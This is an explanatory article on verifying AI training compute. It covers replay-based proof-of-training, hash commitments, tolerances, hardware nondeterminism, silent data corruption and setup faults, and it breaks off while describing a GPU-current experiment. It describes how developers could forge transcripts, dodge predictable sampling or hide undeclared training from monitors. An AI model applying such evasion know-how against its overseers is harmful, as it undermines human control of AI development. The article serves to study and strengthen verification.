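# When proof-of-compute checks fail: causes, interpretation and investigation in the verification of AI training

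## What does a proof-of-compute protocol check?

A proof-of-compute protocol is a procedure for checking a claim about how much computation went into training an AI model and what that computation was. The prover is the company or data-centre operator that makes the claim. The verifier is the domestic regulator, foreign state or international body that checks it. During training, the prover keeps detailed records and publishes short digital fingerprints of them, so that any later change to the records will show. Afterwards, the verifier picks a few stretches of the training run, has them recomputed on separate machines and compares the results with the records.

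Interest in such protocols comes largely from laws that base developers' duties on the size of a training run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as additions or multiplications. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose a systemic risk, and its developer must meet extra duties, such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents. A US executive order set a separate reporting threshold in October 2023, but a second order revoked it in January 2025. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, surveyed these rules and found that the EU, the US and the UK all relied on figures reported by developers and had no independent technical means of checking them. Ansari rates proof-of-training as "requires R&D", a category for mechanisms that are technically plausible but lack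 working prototypes. The field consists of designs and laboratory experiments, and no verification regime is in operation.

### Several names for one idea

"Proof of compute" has no settled meaning in AI governance, and most of the relevant research uses other names. The basic technique comes from *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021), which proposed it for settling who owns a stolen model and for catching faulty or malicious workers when a model's owner distributes training across other people's machines. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) applied the technique to enforcing rules on large training runs and defined a stricter variant, proof-of-training-transcript. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defined proof-of-training-data, in which the prover has to show which data produced a given model. *Mechanisms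 to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls the core step "partial workload re-running", and *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) uses "compute verification" for the wider field.

These labels stand for claims of different strength. Proof-of-learning is meant to show that the prover did at least as much work as training the model requires. Choi and colleagues point out that proof-of-training-data is strictly harder, because anyone who knows the exact dataset can work out the amount of computation from its size, but can't learn anything about the data from the amount of computation. A proof-of-learning scheme also only has to withstand cheats who want to use less computation than the original run, while someone hiding a forbidden training run may be willing to use more.

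Some related proposals don't require recomputation. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes extra processors, attached to AI chips, that would issue "receipts" for what data the chips processed and how. The "proof of work" behind cryptocurrencies is different, since its puzzles exist to be computationally demanding, whereas a training run has its own purpose and the verifier only wants to know that it took place.

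### From training run to verdict

In a hypothetical case, a developer declares a training run of 10^25 FLOP on 10,000 chips. Each chip has a theoretical peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, roughly the figure Shavit uses for Nvidia's H100. Large clusters run below their peak because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another, and this developer declares a utilisation of 40%. The cluster therefore performs 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second and finishes in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. The developer divides the record of the run into 1,000 equal segments, each covering 10^22 FLOP and about 42 minutes of work.

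A model is essentially a list of numbers, called its weights. Each training step takes one batch of data, computes how to change the weights so that the model does better on it, and adjusts them slightly. The record of this process is the training transcript. In Shavit's notation it has three parts: the metadata M (hyperparameters such as the learning rate, the random seed and anything else needed to repeat the run), the data D in the order the model saw it, and a series W of checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights. If the optimizer, the routine that turns each batch into a change to the weights, carries information from step to step, each checkpoint has to include that too. The invented run needs 1,001 checkpoints to mark off its 1,000 segments. Shavit notes that a single checkpoint may take terabytes, so the prover in this case may have to store a petabyte or more until the verifier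 has finished.

The prover then commits to the transcript. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, called a hash, and changing even one bit of the file produces a completely different hash. Nobody can feasibly reconstruct the file from its hash or find a second file with the same hash, so publishing the hash fixes the record without disclosing it. In *SciCheck* (2026), a framework for verifying deep-learning experiments, the prover arranges the checkpoints' hashes in a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs and repeats this with the results until a single root remains. The root goes on a public ledger. To show later that a checkpoint belongs to the committed set, the prover hands over the checkpoint and the few hashes needed to recompute the root, about ten in a tree of a thousand checkpoints.

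A commitment guarantees that the record has not changed since the commitment was published, but it is no evidence that the record was true to begin with. The later steps exist because a developer can hash an invented transcript as easily as a real one.

A verifier cannot practically re-run all training, because, as Choi and colleagues observe, a government verifier would have to spend as much on audits as all AI developers together spend on training. The verifier therefore replays only a sample, which the prover should not be able to predict before committing. *SciCheck* selects the segments using randomness that does not exist until after the commitment, such as the hash of the ledger's next block. In *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for people who pay others to train a model, a committee likewise replays intervals drawn at random after the provider commits. In the earlier scheme by Jia and colleagues,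 the verifier ranks the segments by how far the weights moved and replays the largest movements in each pass through the data. They reasoned that honest updates tend to be small and that a forger's shortcuts tend to show up as jumps. But a prover can compute the same ranking and know in advance which segments the verifier will replay. Shavit reports that later papers demonstrated forgeries that evade the original procedure.

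Replay needs the actual data and weights, which are among the most valuable secrets a developer has. Shavit proposes running it on a trusted cluster, a modest set of chips that both sides have reason to trust. The verifier has to be sure that the cluster computes correctly, and the prover has to be sure that it leaks nothing. To prevent leaks, the cluster has no connection to the outside world and no permanent storage. The verifier supplies the published hashes and the prover supplies the records. The cluster hashes the records, confirms that the hashes match, loads the checkpoint at the start of a chosen segment and repeats the training steps up to the next checkpoint. It outputs only "passed" or "failed". Choi and colleagues simplify the problem by assuming a verifier who may see everything and will keep it safe.

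In the invented case, a trusted cluster of 100 chips, of the same type and at the same utilisation as those used in the original training, takes 2.9 days to re-run one segment. Re-running ten segments, one per cent of the run, takes as long as the original training did.

Replay can only test what the prover declared. If the 10,000 chips also did other work in those 29 days, every declared segment may still reproduce perfectly. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two goals: checking that the declared uses of large-scale compute comply with the rules, and checking that there are no undeclared uses. Part of the second goal is compute accounting, which compares the computation that the declared workloads account for with what the hardware could have done. At theoretical peak, the invented cluster could have performed 2.5 × 10^25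 FLOP in 29 days. The declared work accounts for 10^25 FLOP, or 40% of peak. Whether the remaining 1.5 × 10^25 is ordinary inefficiency depends on whether 40% was the best this workload could do. If 50% was achievable, the cluster could have performed another 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP of undeclared work.

A training run can also be genuine and complete but still forbidden. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which proposes recording the data that enters and leaves a cluster, distinguishes three things: raw evidence of how the compute was used, the correctness of declared workloads, and their compliance with the rules. Replay checks correctness, so someone still has to check whether the run is legal after the verifier accepts the transcript.

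### The 2021 replay rule

The comparison at the heart of all this comes from Jia and colleagues. Let W(t) be the recorded weights at step t, and W(t+k) the recorded weights k steps later. The verifier starts from W(t), performs the k updates with the recorded batches and settings, and arrives at weights of its own, W′(t+k). The segment passes if

d(W′(t+k), W(t+k)) ≤ δ

where d is a measure of distance between two lists of weights, for instance the ordinary straight-line distance extended to millions of dimensions, and δ is the tolerance.

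The tolerance must be small, but it cannot be zero, since hardware and low-level software introduce small random differences even when every setting is the same. Jia and colleagues set it above the largest error measured in honest replays and below the measured distance between two models that share an architecture and a dataset but started from different random weights and saw the data in a different order. Different people might have trained two such models independently.

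In tests on two small image classifiers, replaying the smaller one's training one step at a time gave errors of about 0.1% of the distance between independently trained models. Replaying the whole run from the same initial weights, with the same data order, produced a model about 95% of that distance from the original. Under such a test, even an honest prover's model would look almost unrelated to the replay. The protocol therefore cuts the run into segments and starts each replay from a recorded checkpoint, so that small differences don't build up over the whole run. Even with checkpoints saved only about once per pass through the data, which developers commonly keep anyway, the error stayed well below the distance between independently trained models.

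A fixed δ can be too loose near the end of training. Weights usually move much further early in training than late, so a tolerance that is tight for the first segment may exceed the entire movement of the last one. A replay that left the weights unchanged would then pass. Choi and colleagues divide the replay error by the average distance that the recorded and replayed weights moved from the starting checkpoint, and *SciCheck* also measures the error relative to the segment's movement.

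Jia and colleagues suggest that a law could mandate acceptable ranges for the tolerance δ, which must suit the hardware, the model, the dataset and the spacing of the checkpoints. Legislators who set these ranges would influence how many honest developers fail, because tightening the tolerance causes more false alarms (failed checks on honestly declared runs), though loosening it makes forgery easier.

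If the segment passes, the verifier knows that this data and these settings lead from one recorded checkpoint to a point close to the next. A pass does not show which chips ran the training, or that it ran in the month the developer claims.

### Shavit's design: tying the record to the chips

Proof-of-learning is designed to guard against an impostor who holds a finished model but lacks the true record of its training. A regulator faces nearly the reverse problem, because the prover did the training and has the full, true transcript, but may want to present a different one. Shavit uses the cryptographic term "covert adversary" for a party that would gain from breaking the rule but will do so only if it can still appear compliant.

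The design adds evidence that the prover does not write. At random moments, firmware on each AI chip briefly halts the chip and copies the portion of the model's weights in its memory. It hashes the copy and stores the hash where only the firmware can write, or sends it to a server that the verifier trusts. The moments have to be random because a prover who knew the schedule could swap in innocuous weights just beforehand. A fragment is enough to identify the weights, since a different training process has a negligible chance of producing the same millions of numbers. Shavit's cost estimates are based on one snapshot per chip every ten days. At that rate, the invented run would produce about 29,000 snapshots.

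For each logged snapshot, the prover must report the hashes of a training transcript that leads to it. The verifier physically inspects a random sample of chips to confirm that the prover still owns them and that nobody has tampered with the logging. It also tests the transcripts for those chips' snapshots on the trusted cluster. A register that tracks chip ownership from the factory onwards is meant to prevent training on chips the verifier does not know about.

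All of this depends on the verifier being able to tell a true transcript from a forged one, and Shavit defines this requirement formally. A proof-of-training-transcript protocol is a pair (R, V), where R is the procedure the prover must follow while training and reporting, and V is the verifier's test. V must accept a true transcript with probability above 1 − δ₁, for some small δ₁. A forgery is a transcript that differs substantially from the true one, either in its data (by at least a set number of inserted or deleted items) or in its hyperparameters. The protocol is "J-efficient" if V runs in at most J time, and "F-hard" if no method that takes less than F time can produce a forgery that V accepts with probability above 1 − δ₂. Good protocols have a small J and a very large F.

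The definition is stricter than proof-of-learning because it allows a cheating prover to know the true transcript and to use twice the compute of the original run to produce a convincing false one. Shavit does not claim to have a protocol that meets it, and leaves provably secure and efficient methods to later work. The paper does offer partial defences. The rules could require every run to start from weights that a public random generator produces from a short seed, so that a prover cannot pass off one long run as several short ones, each beginning where the last left off. The prover could also commit to the data and hyperparameters before training starts, when nobody yet knows what weights the snapshots will record. It is not obvious how to extend that defence to online reinforcement learning, where the model's own behaviour generates the data during training. Choi and colleagues exclude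 reinforcement learning from their protocol for the same reason.

Another gap, which Shavit acknowledges, is that firmware has no straightforward way to tell AI training from the climate models and other scientific work that run on the same chips. Until it does, some chips will be exempt from logging, and the guarantee covers only the chips that the prover allows the verifier to monitor.

### Five results and how to read them

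Shavit's procedure ends when the cluster reports that the prover "failed", "prompting an investigation". Under *OVIG*, the provider does not get paid if a single sampled interval fails. That rule may be good enough for a commercial contract, but a regulator considering a penalty, or a state considering an accusation against another state, needs to know what the failure consists of, because some failures are much more conclusive than others.

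A total that is too high is the most informative result. If the developer in the hypothetical example claimed 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the claim would be false whatever the explanation, because 10,000 such chips can do at most 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 29 days. The number of chips, the dates, the peak rate or the total must be wrong. A total that is too low does not by itself disprove the claim.

Missing records can make a prover look guiltier than it may be. Shavit treats a refusal to go through the verification steps as an indication of guilt, as in a financial audit, and Baker and colleagues note that rules could make non-cooperation a violation in itself. Both points concern a prover that refuses to hand something over, but a prover that is unable to do so looks the same from the outside.

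A faulty check is most likely to go unnoticed when it reports a pass. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, gives an example from another kind of check, which compares a chip's electrical current with a reference recording of permitted work. When the recording left out idle periods, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the declared idle time, so the fault was obvious. But if the operator ran training while the reference recording was being made, the monitor could later miss hidden training and raise no alarm on the declared work. Replay checks can also fail unnoticed, for instance when the tolerance is so wide that any segment would pass.

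The readings in the table follow from how the protocols work, since no regime has yet produced such results in practice.

| Result | What it establishes directly | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The hash does not match | The file that the prover supplied differs from the file behind the commitment. | Whether someone altered the record, a disk corrupted it, or a technician exported the wrong version. The training may have been exactly as declared. |
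| A record is missing | The verifier cannot replay that segment, and the prover has not met any duty to keep the record. | Whether the prover lost it, deleted it, is withholding it or never had it. |
| The replay diverges | These records, on this cluster and with this software, do not lead to the recorded checkpoint within the tolerance. | Whether the cause is numerical noise, a badly chosen tolerance, a setup fault on either side, false metadata or a segment that never took place. |
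| The totals do not add up | The declared work and the estimate of what the hardware did cannot both be right. | Whether the estimate is off, the chips were idle or inefficient, someone forgot to log a workload, or someone hid one. |
| Everything passes wrongly | The sampled segments reproduced within the tolerance and the totals agreed. | Whether the check could have detected the violation at all. Nothing in the result itself prompts anyone to ask. |

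## Why might an honest training run fail to reproduce?

A replay can diverge from the record even when the developer declared everything truthfully and both sides followed the protocol. The usual reason is rounding. Computers store most numbers in a fixed number of bits, so nearly every addition leaves a small rounding error, and the error depends on the order of the additions. Much more rarely, a defective chip gets a calculation wrong without reporting a fault.

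### Why the order of addition matters

In exact arithmetic, 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.2 and 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.1 both equal 0.2. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) uses this example to show that the order of operations can change the result in FP32, a format that stores each number in 32 bits, or roughly seven significant digits. Subtracting 0.1 first gives about 0.200000003, the closest FP32 can get to 0.2. Adding 0.2 first gives about 0.200000018, because the machine rounds the intermediate result of 0.3 and the subtraction doesn't undo that rounding.

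Training software often stores numbers in 16 bits, which can make the discrepancy much bigger. Another example in the same paper adds 10.02, 13.1628 (to four decimal places) and 0.2 in two different orders. In FP32 the results differ by about two millionths. But the sum happens to lie halfway between two neighbouring 16-bit numbers, so one result rounds up to 23.391 and the other down to 23.375, which makes the gap about 8,000 times as wide.

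### What changes the order

Each number a model layer produces is typically a sum of many products. A GPU, the kind of chip used for most AI training, splits this sum among many parallel threads and then combines their partial results. Several factors determine how it splits the sum and combines the results.

Timing alone can prevent an honest training run from reproducing. Some kernels (small programs that run on the GPU) let each thread add its part to a running total as soon as it finishes, so the order of additions can change every time the kernel runs. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a large language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, names these "atomic" additions as a frequent source of variation in training. *DASH* (2026) measured the effect in attention, the part of a language model that relates each word to the others. The gradients (the numbers the optimizer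 uses to update the weights) differed by about 2.4 × 10^-4 between identical runs with ordinary kernels, but were the same in every run with deterministic kernels.

Many kernels also add numbers in a different order when they process more examples at once. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab traced most of the unexplained variation in language models' answers to this cause, because a busy server handles more requests together. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites measurements in which one 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy shifted by up to nine percentage points with the batch size, the number of GPUs and the GPU generation. Ordinary training usually keeps the batch size fixed, but reinforcement learning is more exposed to this variation because the model produces its own training data by answering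 prompts.

The number of chips matters because large runs split single multiplications between several chips. Each chip adds up its own share before they pool the results, so a different split changes the order of addition. This is a problem for a verifier with a small trusted cluster, such as the one in the hypothetical case above, where 100 chips have to repeat what 10,000 chips computed. An honest replay will differ from the record unless the software keeps the order of addition the same for any number of chips.

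Chip types differ in their number of compute units and amount of fast memory, so software libraries divide the work differently on each. Srivastava and colleagues trained the same models on three types of Nvidia GPU, with the same software version and random seed, and with every deterministic setting switched on. Repeat runs on one type matched exactly, but runs on different types produced different trained models. An image classifier's overall accuracy ranged only from 89.9% to 90.7%, but its scores for individual images varied considerably more.

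Small differences grow because every step starts from the weights that the last one produced, so a single differing bit slightly changes the next gradient, which changes the next weights. In the experiments by Srivastava and colleagues, the models kept moving apart during training, though they stayed much closer together than models trained on differently shuffled data. Jia and colleagues' replay of a whole run drifted much further, so the expected drift has to be measured for each setup.

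### Accepting small differences

Longer segments let the prover store fewer checkpoints, but under the 2021 replay rule they need a wider tolerance, which leaves more room for cheating.

Tests in *OVIG* simulated a provider that tries to push particular predictions of a 4-billion-parameter language model towards a chosen wrong answer while staying within the tolerance. A tolerance on weight distance blocked every attempt when each segment was one step long, but every attempt succeeded when segments were 2,000 steps long.

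*OVIG* compares gradients instead of weights. The verifier replays a segment and ends up with two versions of the final weights, its own and the provider's. It runs the same batch of data through both and computes a gradient from each. For the j-th number in the gradient, with replayed value x′ⱼ and claimed value x*ⱼ, it calculates an absolute difference and a relative one:

|x′ⱼ − x*ⱼ| and |x′ⱼ − x*ⱼ| / (max(|x′ⱼ|, |x*ⱼ|) + ε)

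where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. It then sorts each set of differences and reads off percentiles from the 1st to the 100th. The segment passes only if every percentile lies within a boundary fixed in advance. A single overall distance could hide a large change to a few numbers, whereas the highest percentiles reveal it.

To set the boundary, the customer or an independent service trains honestly for a few segments before the provider starts, then replays those segments on a range of chips. The tests used nine Nvidia models and one from AMD. For each number in the gradient, the customer or service records the largest difference between these honest runs. The boundary is the percentiles of those largest differences, multiplied by a safety factor of three.

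Even without the safety factor, a boundary based on the first 100 steps wrongly rejected at most 0.433% of the next 3,000 honest steps. With the safety factor, boundaries also worked fairly well in settings they had not been calibrated for. Switching between three GPU types caused no false rejections, and changing the input length gave a false rejection rate of at most 0.1%. The highest rate was 1.1%, when a boundary calibrated on mathematics problems was applied to a set of general instructions.

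These rates are for single segments, and an audit samples many. If a run has K segments, of which R would fail honestly, the chance that a sample of q segments contains at least one false alarm is

1 − C(K − R, q) / C(K, q)

where C(n, q) is the number of ways of choosing q items from n. The hypothetical run has 1,000 segments. At a false rejection rate of 1.1%, 11 of them would fail, and an audit of ten segments would have roughly a one in ten chance of hitting at least one. At 0.1% the chance is one in a hundred. Under a rule that punishes any single failure, this is the number that matters to an honest developer.

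The boundary caught every crude deviation in the tests: skipping a tenth of each batch, reusing old gradients, computing in an undeclared lower precision and altering the input data. These exceeded the boundary by average factors of about 700 to more than two million, so a wide gap separates honest drift from this kind of cheating. None of the targeted manipulations that stayed inside the boundary changed the prediction they aimed at. When a committee of five replayed 5% of the segments, each 2,000 steps long, total computation rose by 14.3%, excluding calibration.

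The evidence is still narrow because the experiments retrained parts of existing models, with at most about a billion trainable parameters, rather than a frontier model on thousands of chips. *OVIG* acknowledges that a boundary may stop being valid after a substantial change to the model, software or hardware.

### Recording rounding decisions

Srivastava and colleagues wanted different chips to produce exactly the same results, so that the trainer and auditor could compare hashes instead of measuring how far apart their results were. In their method, the trainer computes each layer in 64-bit precision and rounds the result to 32 bits. Differences between chips are mostly in the lowest of the 64 bits, so rounding usually removes them. It fails when a value is close to the midpoint between two 32-bit numbers, because one chip may round up and the other down. The trainer therefore logs which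 way it rounded such values, and an auditor who repeats the training on another chip uses the log to round them the same way.

The auditor must not copy the trainer's rounding direction in every case. When a value is very close to a 32-bit number, the two chips' results may fall on either side of that number and still both round to it. Copying the trainer's direction would then make the auditor round to the wrong neighbour. So the trainer records "up" or "down" only if the value is further than a threshold τ from its nearest 32-bit number, and otherwise records "ignore".

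Rounding with the log worked for every pairing of the three GPU types, when training ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million parameters, and fine-tuning GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. Rounding alone did not stop the models from diverging. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long.

The main drawback is the size of the log. For GPT-2, it took up about 20 MB per training step after compression, and each step covered only 512 tokens, or word fragments. At the same rate per token, a run on ten trillion tokens would need around 400 petabytes, and a larger model would need more because it has more and wider layers. Nearly all of that storage is wasted, because the auditor only had to correct its rounding about 20 to 25 times per step, but the trainer can't yet predict which values will need correcting. Srivastava and colleagues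 also did not adapt the method to training spread over many chips.

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) raises the more basic objection that nothing guarantees the differences between chips will stay in the extra bits. If they don't, an honest replay can still fail.

### Fixing the order of operations

*Verde*'s own solution is a library called RepOps, which makes every chip add in the same order. Each entry in the product of two matrices is a sum. RepOps lets the chip work on different entries in parallel and in any order, but always adds the terms within each entry in a fixed sequence. Chips that follow the same floating-point standard then produce identical bits, so nobody has to store a log.

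RepOps leaves some of the chip's parallel capacity unused, which slows training. The slowdown is greatest for small models because they have less work to spread across the chip. Training DistilBERT (66 million parameters) took about four times as long on an Nvidia A100. The 2025 version of RepOps also supports only 32-bit arithmetic on a single GPU.

*Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) extends the idea to several chips. It combines partial results in a fixed binary tree, adding them in pairs, then adding those sums in pairs, and so on. The additions follow the same pattern however many GPUs share the work. The method covers inference (running a finished model), but training would need the same property for a trusted cluster to replay it on fewer chips than the developer used.

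Determinism slows training far less when developers only want a run to repeat on their own machines. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, report that deterministic training at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had no measurable effect on speed. *FoldAttention* (2026) found a noticeable slowdown in the deterministic modes of two widely used attention kernels, but introduced a deterministic kernel that almost eliminated the slowdown over a whole training step. The slowdown is larger when a server must give the same answer at any batch size, as in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), which describes SGLang, a popular open-source system for running language models.

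| Approach | What stays identical | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding logs (Srivastava and colleagues) | Training on three Nvidia GPU types | 20–40% more time for the trainer and 30–70% for the auditor, plus the log |
| RepOps (Arun and colleagues) | Training on different GPU types, one GPU at a time | 67% more time for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on an A100, and 374% on an older T4 |
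| Deterministic modes of FlashAttention-3 and -4 (*FoldAttention*) | Repeated gradient calculations in attention | 24% and 19% more time for that calculation |
| New deterministic attention kernel (*FoldAttention*) | The same, also when the batch changes | Within 0.5% of the usual time for a full training step of a 1-billion-parameter Llama |
| ByteDance's deterministic training (Zheng and colleagues) | Repeated training on the company's own cluster | Within 0.01% of the usual step time |
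| Batch-invariant inference (LMSYS) | Answers at any batch size | 34% overhead, down from 61.5% in Thinking Machines' first version |

Determinism slows inference more than training because the batch size keeps changing during inference, and the fastest kernels adapt to it. *LLM-42* (2026) measured a 56% fall in throughput when one request that needed determinism forced a whole batch onto slower kernels. Reinforcement learning can incur both slowdowns, since it alternates between inference and training.

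### Would the whole software stack have to be frozen?

Critics of exact replay argue that it requires every component to be deterministic: the training framework, the mathematical libraries, the communication between chips, the compiler, every custom kernel and the data pipeline. Some operations have no deterministic version. Vendors keep much of the code closed, so developers can't fix it themselves, and any update may change the order of additions somewhere. Requiring exact replay would force developers to freeze the whole stack or retest it after every update. Honest developers would have to do this too, and some might move their work to hardware outside the scheme.

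Some large developers already train deterministically for their own benefit. DeepSeek made its kernels deterministic from end to end, with what it calls "minimal performance overhead", because this helps with debugging and keeps the different stages of training consistent. Zheng and colleagues report that exact replay reduced debugging time at ByteDance by 70%. *No More Train-Inference Mismatch*, from the developers of the open-source inference system vLLM, reports that rewards in a reinforcement-learning run on a small model were higher when the inference and training software matched bit for bit than when they used different kernels.

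This addresses the worry about speed better than the one about maintenance. ByteDance and DeepSeek control their own software and hardware, whereas a verifier has to reproduce their results on a separate cluster, perhaps months later and perhaps with a different number of chips. DeepSeek also did much more than change a few settings. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* describes how even the compiler has to avoid shortcuts that would change a single bit.

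Still, the freeze could be narrower than critics suggest. A replay needs the software that the original run used, so a developer could archive that version until the audit deadline passes and update everything else. The two sides would have to show in advance that the archived version gives matching results on the trusted cluster. If it doesn't, the verifier can accept differences within a calibrated tolerance, though this would cause some false alarms and could let some changes go undetected.

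### Chips that compute wrongly

Even a deterministic training run can fail to reproduce if a chip makes mistakes. In silent data corruption, hardware returns a wrong result without signaling an error. An honest developer may never notice, but rerunning the computation on a chip without the fault will give a different result.

*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 18 incidents of silent corruption and 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours of monitored training at ByteDance, or about one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours. It also cites a report from Meta that a run on 16,000 GPUs had a hardware failure every 2.78 hours, and that silent corruption caused about 1.4% of these failures, which works out at one incident per 3.2 million GPU-hours. At these rates, the hypothetical run of 10,000 chips for 29 days would have between two and four incidents. The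 counts include only detected corruption, so the true rate could be higher.

The faults are hard to reproduce. After withdrawing 23 defective GPUs from service, Zheng and colleagues repeatedly replayed the workloads that had exposed their faults. Some GPUs failed on every replay, but the rarest failure appeared in about one replay in 100 million. Standard stress tests missed over 60% of the defective devices. Testing chips once, before training starts, wouldn't be enough either, because 40% of the faults first appeared around a year after installation.

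Lei and colleagues examined one GPU that had produced a visible error in only one of 50 identical training runs. They traced the fault to a matrix multiplication whose correct result was −8.58 × 10^20. The GPU occasionally returned a number near zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity instead. This happened only for inputs within certain ranges, so a test with other inputs would have missed the fault.

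Errors as large as these can disrupt training, but many do not. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) deliberately introduced faults. Some of the resulting corruption resembled harmless numerical noise, while some caused sudden spikes in the loss (the measure of error that training is meant to reduce) or stopped the model from improving. Hukerikar, Saxena and colleagues (2026) simulated hardware faults in 7,664 training runs and found that language models withstand infrequent faults. A run can therefore produce a good model and still contain a segment that nobody can reproduce.

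Simulated faults may not behave like real ones, so Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, compared training on healthy machines with training on machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn because of silent errors. They first had to make the training deterministic to distinguish hardware errors from ordinary rounding. A verifier must also distinguish the two, but rounding in low-precision training can be large enough to conceal corruption, as Lei and colleagues note. A tolerance-based check may therefore pass a segment that contains a hardware error.

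### What honest failures look like in the data

Ordinary rounding changes many numbers by small amounts, and the differences grow gradually with the length of the replayed segment. If the verifier's chips or layout differ from the developer's, this drift should appear in every segment. In *OVIG*'s tests, honest differences in the gradients were largest early in training and then declined. When both sides use the same deterministic stack and equivalent hardware, there should be no drift, so even one differing bit needs an explanation.

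A single hardware error looks more like an isolated jump. Suppose a chip corrupts the weights during segment 412 of the hypothetical run. The corrupted weights become the recorded starting point for segment 413, which a healthy cluster can reproduce. The audit would show one failure between two passes. A developer who invented segment 412 to join two genuine stretches of training would leave the same pattern, so an auditor can't tell from a lone jump whether the developer was honest.

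A defective chip that stays in service can cause several failures at irregular points in the run. Zheng and colleagues describe a case in which ByteDance's engineers started ten runs from the same checkpoint. The loss spiked in the first two runs, was normal in the next two, and spiked at different steps in four of the last six. A software bug would normally cause trouble at the same step each time. All the faults that Lei and colleagues detected recurred on the same devices, so it may help to check whether the failed segments share a chip. This is possible only if the developer recorded which chip did which part of the work. Finding the first step that diverges can narrow the search. The defective chip may also belong to the verifier, in which case an honest record will sometimes fail on that chip and pass on others.

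## Which setup faults make a check fail or pass wrongly?

Many failed checks will have more mundane causes than rounding or a defective chip, such as an unsaved file, the wrong software or an unmonitored cable. Kimpson distinguishes loud failures, which raise alarms on honestly declared work, from silent ones, which let a violation through without one. A loud failure may bring an honest developer under suspicion, but it gives someone a reason to look for the cause, which a silent failure does not.

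### Missing and damaged records

Some models use dropout, which switches off random parts of the model at every training step. The software derives its random choices from a seed. If the prover did not save the seed, the replay switches off different parts and almost every segment fails.

A missing optimizer state has a similar effect. Adam, a widely used optimizer, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of recent gradients and one of their squares. If a checkpoint contains only the weights, the replay restarts both averages from zero, so its first updates differ from the recorded ones. Both faults produce mismatches large enough to fail the check unless the tolerance is very wide.

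An unrecorded software version is harder to recognise, because the replay may run normally and differ from the record only by rounding. An exact comparison will then fail, but a comparison with a tolerance may pass and leave the gap in the record unnoticed.

The effect of a damaged checkpoint depends on when the damage happened. If a disk corrupts the file after the prover has hashed it, the file no longer matches its hash. If the file was already wrong when the prover hashed it, the hash matches, but the segment that should end at this checkpoint and the one that starts from it both fail. A chip error during training usually makes only one segment fail. In the hypothetical run of 1,000 segments, an audit of ten has a 2% chance of including either of the segments next to the bad checkpoint. Most such faults would therefore go undetected, as would most lost records.

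Losing a record can have severe consequences if the verifier later asks for it. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya) describes a draft design for checks between rival states, in which devices called network taps hash all traffic entering and leaving a group of AI servers. A prover that can't produce the data behind a challenged hash fails outright, whereas a replay that doesn't reproduce the recorded output only leads to an investigation, since the cause may be innocent.

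This strict rule covers records that are easy to get wrong. If a prover saves space by regenerating old traffic when the verifier asks for it, the regenerated traffic could fail to match even if its content is correct, because ordinary operating systems don't always divide the same data into network packets in the same way. The alternative is to store all the traffic, which *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates at up to 1,260 petabytes a year for a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, under deliberately pessimistic assumptions. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, under 1% of the cost of such a data centre.

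The prover also needs an index of what each hash covers. In an example from the same paper, each hash covers 150 packets and two answers take up 120 and 70 packets, so the first hash covers the whole first answer and 30 packets of the second. If the index is off by one packet, an honest prover supplies the wrong data and the hash does not match. If the data centre encrypts its internal traffic, the prover must also keep the keys, or nobody can read the data behind a matching hash.

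### Faults in the verifier's equipment

A verifier that replays a run on the wrong hardware or software may reject an honest record because of rounding differences. The failure is easy to notice, but the developer gets the blame. If replays on the same cluster start failing for several unrelated developers, the cluster is probably at fault.

A mistake in the comparison can go unnoticed. If the program reads the recorded checkpoint twice, instead of reading the record once and the replayed result once, every segment will match. Cankaya's design would make this kind of mistake less likely, although its purpose is to stop a compromised machine from faking a match. A fast machine repeats the computation without receiving the claimed output, and a separate, much simpler device compares the two outputs. At least three such systems, built from different hardware and software, must agree before any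 verdict leaves the facility. A fault in one of them blocks the verdict and triggers an investigation, but a fault they all share can still go undetected.

If a sensor used for compute accounting, such as a power meter, reads too high, the hardware appears to have done more work than the developer declared. If it reads too low, undeclared work can go uncounted.

### The GPU current experiment

Kimpson tested how much a sensor-based check depends on the recordings used to set it up. Kimpson clamped a current probe to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 GPU and recorded 23.4 hours of work. Every AI workload used the same small language model of 168 million parameters. The declared work was reading prompts, generating text and idling. In other runs, the GPU trained the model, either openly or disguised in one of five ways, such as alternating training with inference or running both at the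 same time.

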